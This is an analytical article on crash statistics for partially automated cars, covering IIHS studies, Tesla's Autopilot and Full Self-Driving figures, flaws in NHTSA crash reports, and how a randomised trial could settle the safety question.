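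| | 2017–19 Nissan Rogue | 2013–17 BMW and Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 8% fewer claims | 13% fewer claims |
| With adaptive cruise control as well | No further benefit | 25% fewer claims |
| With partial automation as well | No further benefit | No further significant benefit |

Insurance claims are a weak test of partial automation. The data come from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States, but according to IIHS they don't show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. If a fifth of claims came from motorway crashes, drivers used the system for half of their motorway miles, and it prevented 30% of crashes while it was on, total claims would fall by only 3%, which would be easy to miss.

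Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the same models. Her study, *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), counted rear-end and lane-departure crashes per mile on motorways and similar roads, where drivers are meant to use these systems. Automotive Dive reported that BMWs with partial automation crashed no less often than those with only lane departure prevention, but Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had lower crash rates than Nissans with simpler assistance.

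The Nissan result is the best independent evidence of a benefit, but it does not show that the automation was responsible. People who pay for a better-equipped car may drive differently, and the car may differ in other ways. Cicchino also examined roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, which is a useful check because a feature designed for motorways should make little difference there.

HLDI had earlier found lower insurance losses for Nissans with ProPILOT Assist but cautioned that it might be "premature" to credit the system's steering. Lane departure systems had not consistently reduced losses in its previous research. Nissan always sold its cruise control with lane departure prevention, so HLDI could not separate their effects.

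The strongest reply to IIHS is *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (Lennox, Scully and colleagues, 2024), a review by researchers at the consultancy Exponent. It found that studies of attention had mixed results, but every statistically significant result in the crash studies pointed to fewer crashes with Level 2 systems. For three of the four systems HLDI had studied, those from Tesla, BMW and Audi, at least one type of insurance claim was significantly lower.

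The BMW and IIHS results seem to conflict, probably because they rest on different comparisons. Lennox and colleagues describe comparisons with cars that have no Level 2 technology, so any other safety features sold in the same package may have contributed to the BMW result. IIHS examines what partial automation adds to those features.

The review is still good evidence that partial automation has not made driving much more dangerous, but it is weaker evidence against a modest increase in risk, since several of the studies were too small to detect one. A study that compared driving with General Motors' Super Cruise on and off included only eight relevant crashes.

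### Why road type matters so much

Tesla can compare crashes with its systems on and off because its cars send it data. But drivers have mostly used Autopilot on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads with or without it.

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much road type affects the comparison of crash rates with and without Autopilot. Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021 implied a crash rate 43% lower with Autopilot than in manual driving with emergency braking and other safety features on. In a study of 28 cars, mostly Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with about 30% of manual miles. Crashes per mile were 2.01 times as frequent off freeways as on them in a large study of American drivers.

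From these figures we can work out how different the two crash rates would be if Autopilot had no effect at all. Counting the risk of a freeway mile as 1:

- Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07
- Manual driving: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The mix of roads alone would make the Autopilot rate about 37% lower, which accounts for most of the 43% difference. After adjusting for the mix of roads, Goodall found that the Autopilot rate was only 10% lower.

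He also estimated that adjusting for the age of Tesla's drivers would raise the company's reported crash rates by 11%. This matters when comparing Teslas with all American cars because a smaller share of Tesla owners are in the age groups that crash most. Both adjustments rest on small surveys and assume that Tesla drivers follow national patterns, so they are better evidence that the original figure is unreliable than of what the correct figure would be.

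Lennox and colleagues later applied Goodall's method to more of Tesla's data and got a better result for the company. They found that the Autopilot crash rate started about a fifth below the manual motorway rate, and that the gap widened over time. The difference was statistically significant, but the method does not account for weather, traffic or who was driving.

In January 2017 NHTSA stated that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, its automatic steering. Quality Control Systems Corporation sued for the data, repeated the analysis, and concluded in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) that the claim was not well-founded. Calculating such a rate requires reliable mileage data as well as a reliable count of crashes.

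### Tesla's figures for 2025

Tesla now separates its data by road type. Its submission for European approval covers January to October 2025 in North America and defines a "major collision" as one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. The table shows Tesla's reported major collisions per million miles. The figures for manual driving are for cars with emergency braking and other active safety features.

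| Road | Full Self-Driving | Manual driving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial (main through road) | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector (busier local road) | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

Across all roads, the rate of major collisions was 61% lower with Full Self-Driving than with manual driving. If we weight both groups by the manual drivers' mix of roads, the difference shrinks to 48%. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, given 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles of Full Self-Driving.

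The main weakness of Tesla's comparison is that drivers choose when to use the system. They may take over in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, and any crash that follows is more likely to be counted as manual driving. As with its fatigue figures, Tesla does not adjust for driving conditions, and it says readers should not treat the results as causal estimates.

The cars differ too. The Full Self-Driving figures include only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the 25 billion miles of manual driving appear to include older cars. Tesla could remove this difference by using only Hardware 4 cars in both groups, as it did in its analysis of lane changes.

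Tesla counts a crash against Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any point in the 5 seconds before it. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety of automated vehicles, objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that this leaves out crashes in which the driver took over earlier but could not recover. He prefers the 30 seconds in NHTSA's reporting rules. A car at 70 mph covers about 156 metres in 5 seconds and 940 metres in 30, so the longer window would also include crashes that had nothing to do with the system. Tesla could publish the crash rate for several windows to show whether the choice matters.

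Koopman also notes that a very severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. He says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla received no data. Missing crashes would make both rates in the table too low, so they distort a comparison with other companies' cars more than one between Teslas.

The trend is less clear than the overall difference. On highways, the rate with Full Self-Driving was 17% higher in 2025 than in 2024, although an increase of that size could easily be due to chance. Tesla says manual driving also got slightly worse on highways, but the rate it reports for manually driven cars with active safety features fell slightly, from 0.215 to 0.213. Off the highway, the rates with Full Self-Driving fell by about 40%. The highway increase is consistent with drivers watching less while the car makes fewer errors, but several other explanations fit equally well.

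#### Early results from Europe

Tesla has also published figures for the five EU countries that had approved Full Self-Driving by the summer of 2026. According to EVwire (2026), the system had no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles between 10 April and 26 July, compared with 88 in 266.8 million miles of manual driving. At the manual rate, there would be about 8.6 collisions in 26.0 million miles, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 5,000.

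Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the figures, but early adopters choosing easy trips could explain them. According to zecar (2026), no third party has verified the figures. Tesla started counting when each country approved the system, so many of these drivers had used it for at most a few months. Some of the field studies suggest that drivers are most careful in these early months.

### The claim of "10 times safer"

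Tesla's executives have made much larger claims by comparing Full Self-Driving with the average American car. Tesla's figures for a recent 12-month period, as reported by Teslarati (2026) and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), show how much depends on the comparison:

| | Miles per major collision | Full Self-Driving goes farther by a factor of |
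|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 5.3 million | |
| Manual Tesla with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 |
| Manual Tesla without them | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 660,000 | 8.0 |

The US average includes many old cars without modern safety features. Electrek, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports an average age of 4.1 years for Teslas and 12.8 years for all cars in the US. A new car of almost any make would compare well with the US average, even without automation.

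The comparison also uses different crash criteria for each side. Tesla says it based the US average on federal estimates of all vehicles involved in crashes where at least one vehicle was towed. Many of those vehicles had no airbag deployment. When Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan, compared only airbag crashes on both sides for Reuters, a claimed factor of 10 fell to about 3. That figure still does not account for the age of the cars.

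Some errors in the comparison make Tesla look worse. The federal data depend on police reports, and Tesla cites NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Tesla also argues that the most direct comparison is with its own manually driven cars. Koopman agrees that this is the right baseline for judging whether the system helps. Using Tesla's earlier highway figures, he calculated an improvement by a factor of 1.8 at most, and he doubts that the data can support even that.

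According to Koopman, General Motors has claimed that Super Cruise users had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles. But if the car makes a mistake, its driver brakes hard in response, and another car hits it from behind, the crash may count as the other driver's fault.

### Why NHTSA's crash reports cannot give a rate

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 or above. These reports can't show which system is safest, although journalists often use them to rank companies.

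The main reason is that the order does not collect mileage. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complain that manufacturers do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Cars driven by hand also have no matching set of reports. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of possible defects. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes watching for incidents from comparing risk, and notes that several reports may describe a single crash.

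Manufacturers also learn about crashes in different ways, and those that hear about fewer of their crashes appear safer. Streetsblog California (2022) explained that Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, whereas some other companies rely on customers' claims.

The two BlueCruise crashes led the NTSB to examine this problem. It found that Ford's data collection does not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment, and that manufacturers can be slow to learn of crashes involving partial automation. It also found that companies differ in how many incidents they report and where they get their information, and concluded that NHTSA's data are "likely not comprehensive".

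Here is how these gaps could mislead, using two invented companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 2 billion | 200 million |
| Actual crashes | 200 | 40 |
| Share the company learns about | 95% | 50% |
| Crashes reported | 190 | 20 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Company B's cars crash twice as often per mile as company A's, but company A has almost ten times as many crash reports. Dividing the reports by mileage makes the two companies look about the same, because company B detects a smaller share of its crashes. Publishing mileage would help NHTSA compare companies, but the agency also needs all of them to detect crashes equally well.

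According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details from its reports as confidential business information. They want NHTSA to require data on mileage, fleet size, crash severity, road type and driving conditions, along with the method behind any public safety claim.

### A comparison that would settle it

The most convincing test would be a randomised trial. A manufacturer would take owners whose cars have the same hardware and safety features, and give partial automation to a random half of them. Independent researchers would then count all crashes in both groups, whether or not the system was on. Drivers' choices about when to use the system would then not distort the result, and researchers would not need a 5-second window to decide which crashes to attribute to it.

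The trial would have to be large because serious crashes are rare. Suppose that cars without the system have 0.5 major collisions per million miles, close to Tesla's manual rate, that each car covers 12,000 miles a year, and that owners use the system for 40% of their miles. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need roughly this many cars for a year:

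| Effect while the system is on | Effect on all major collisions | Cars in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% fewer | 20% fewer | 60,000 |
| 20% fewer | 8% fewer | 390,000 |

Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States and already offers periodic free trials of Full Self-Driving, so it could run an experiment large enough to detect an effect the size of the one it reports. The experiment should last well over a year, because drivers' attention may keep changing as they get used to the system.

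Without a trial, researchers could compare the same drivers in the same cars on the same stretches of road, in similar weather and at similar times of day, with the system on and off. They would need a common definition of a crash and access to the original data. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, offer a partial model. They calculated human drivers' crash rates in several American cities by crash type and severity, separating freeways from other streets. A similar benchmark for Level 2 cars should also match vehicle age and safety equipment.

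Fatal crashes should be counted separately, because a count based on airbag deployments gives a survivable collision the same weight as one that kills a pedestrian. Koopman criticises Tesla for not publishing a separate count of fatal crashes. A system that reduces crashes overall could also increase one kind, such as collisions with stopped cars at night, and regulators could still require the manufacturer to fix that problem.
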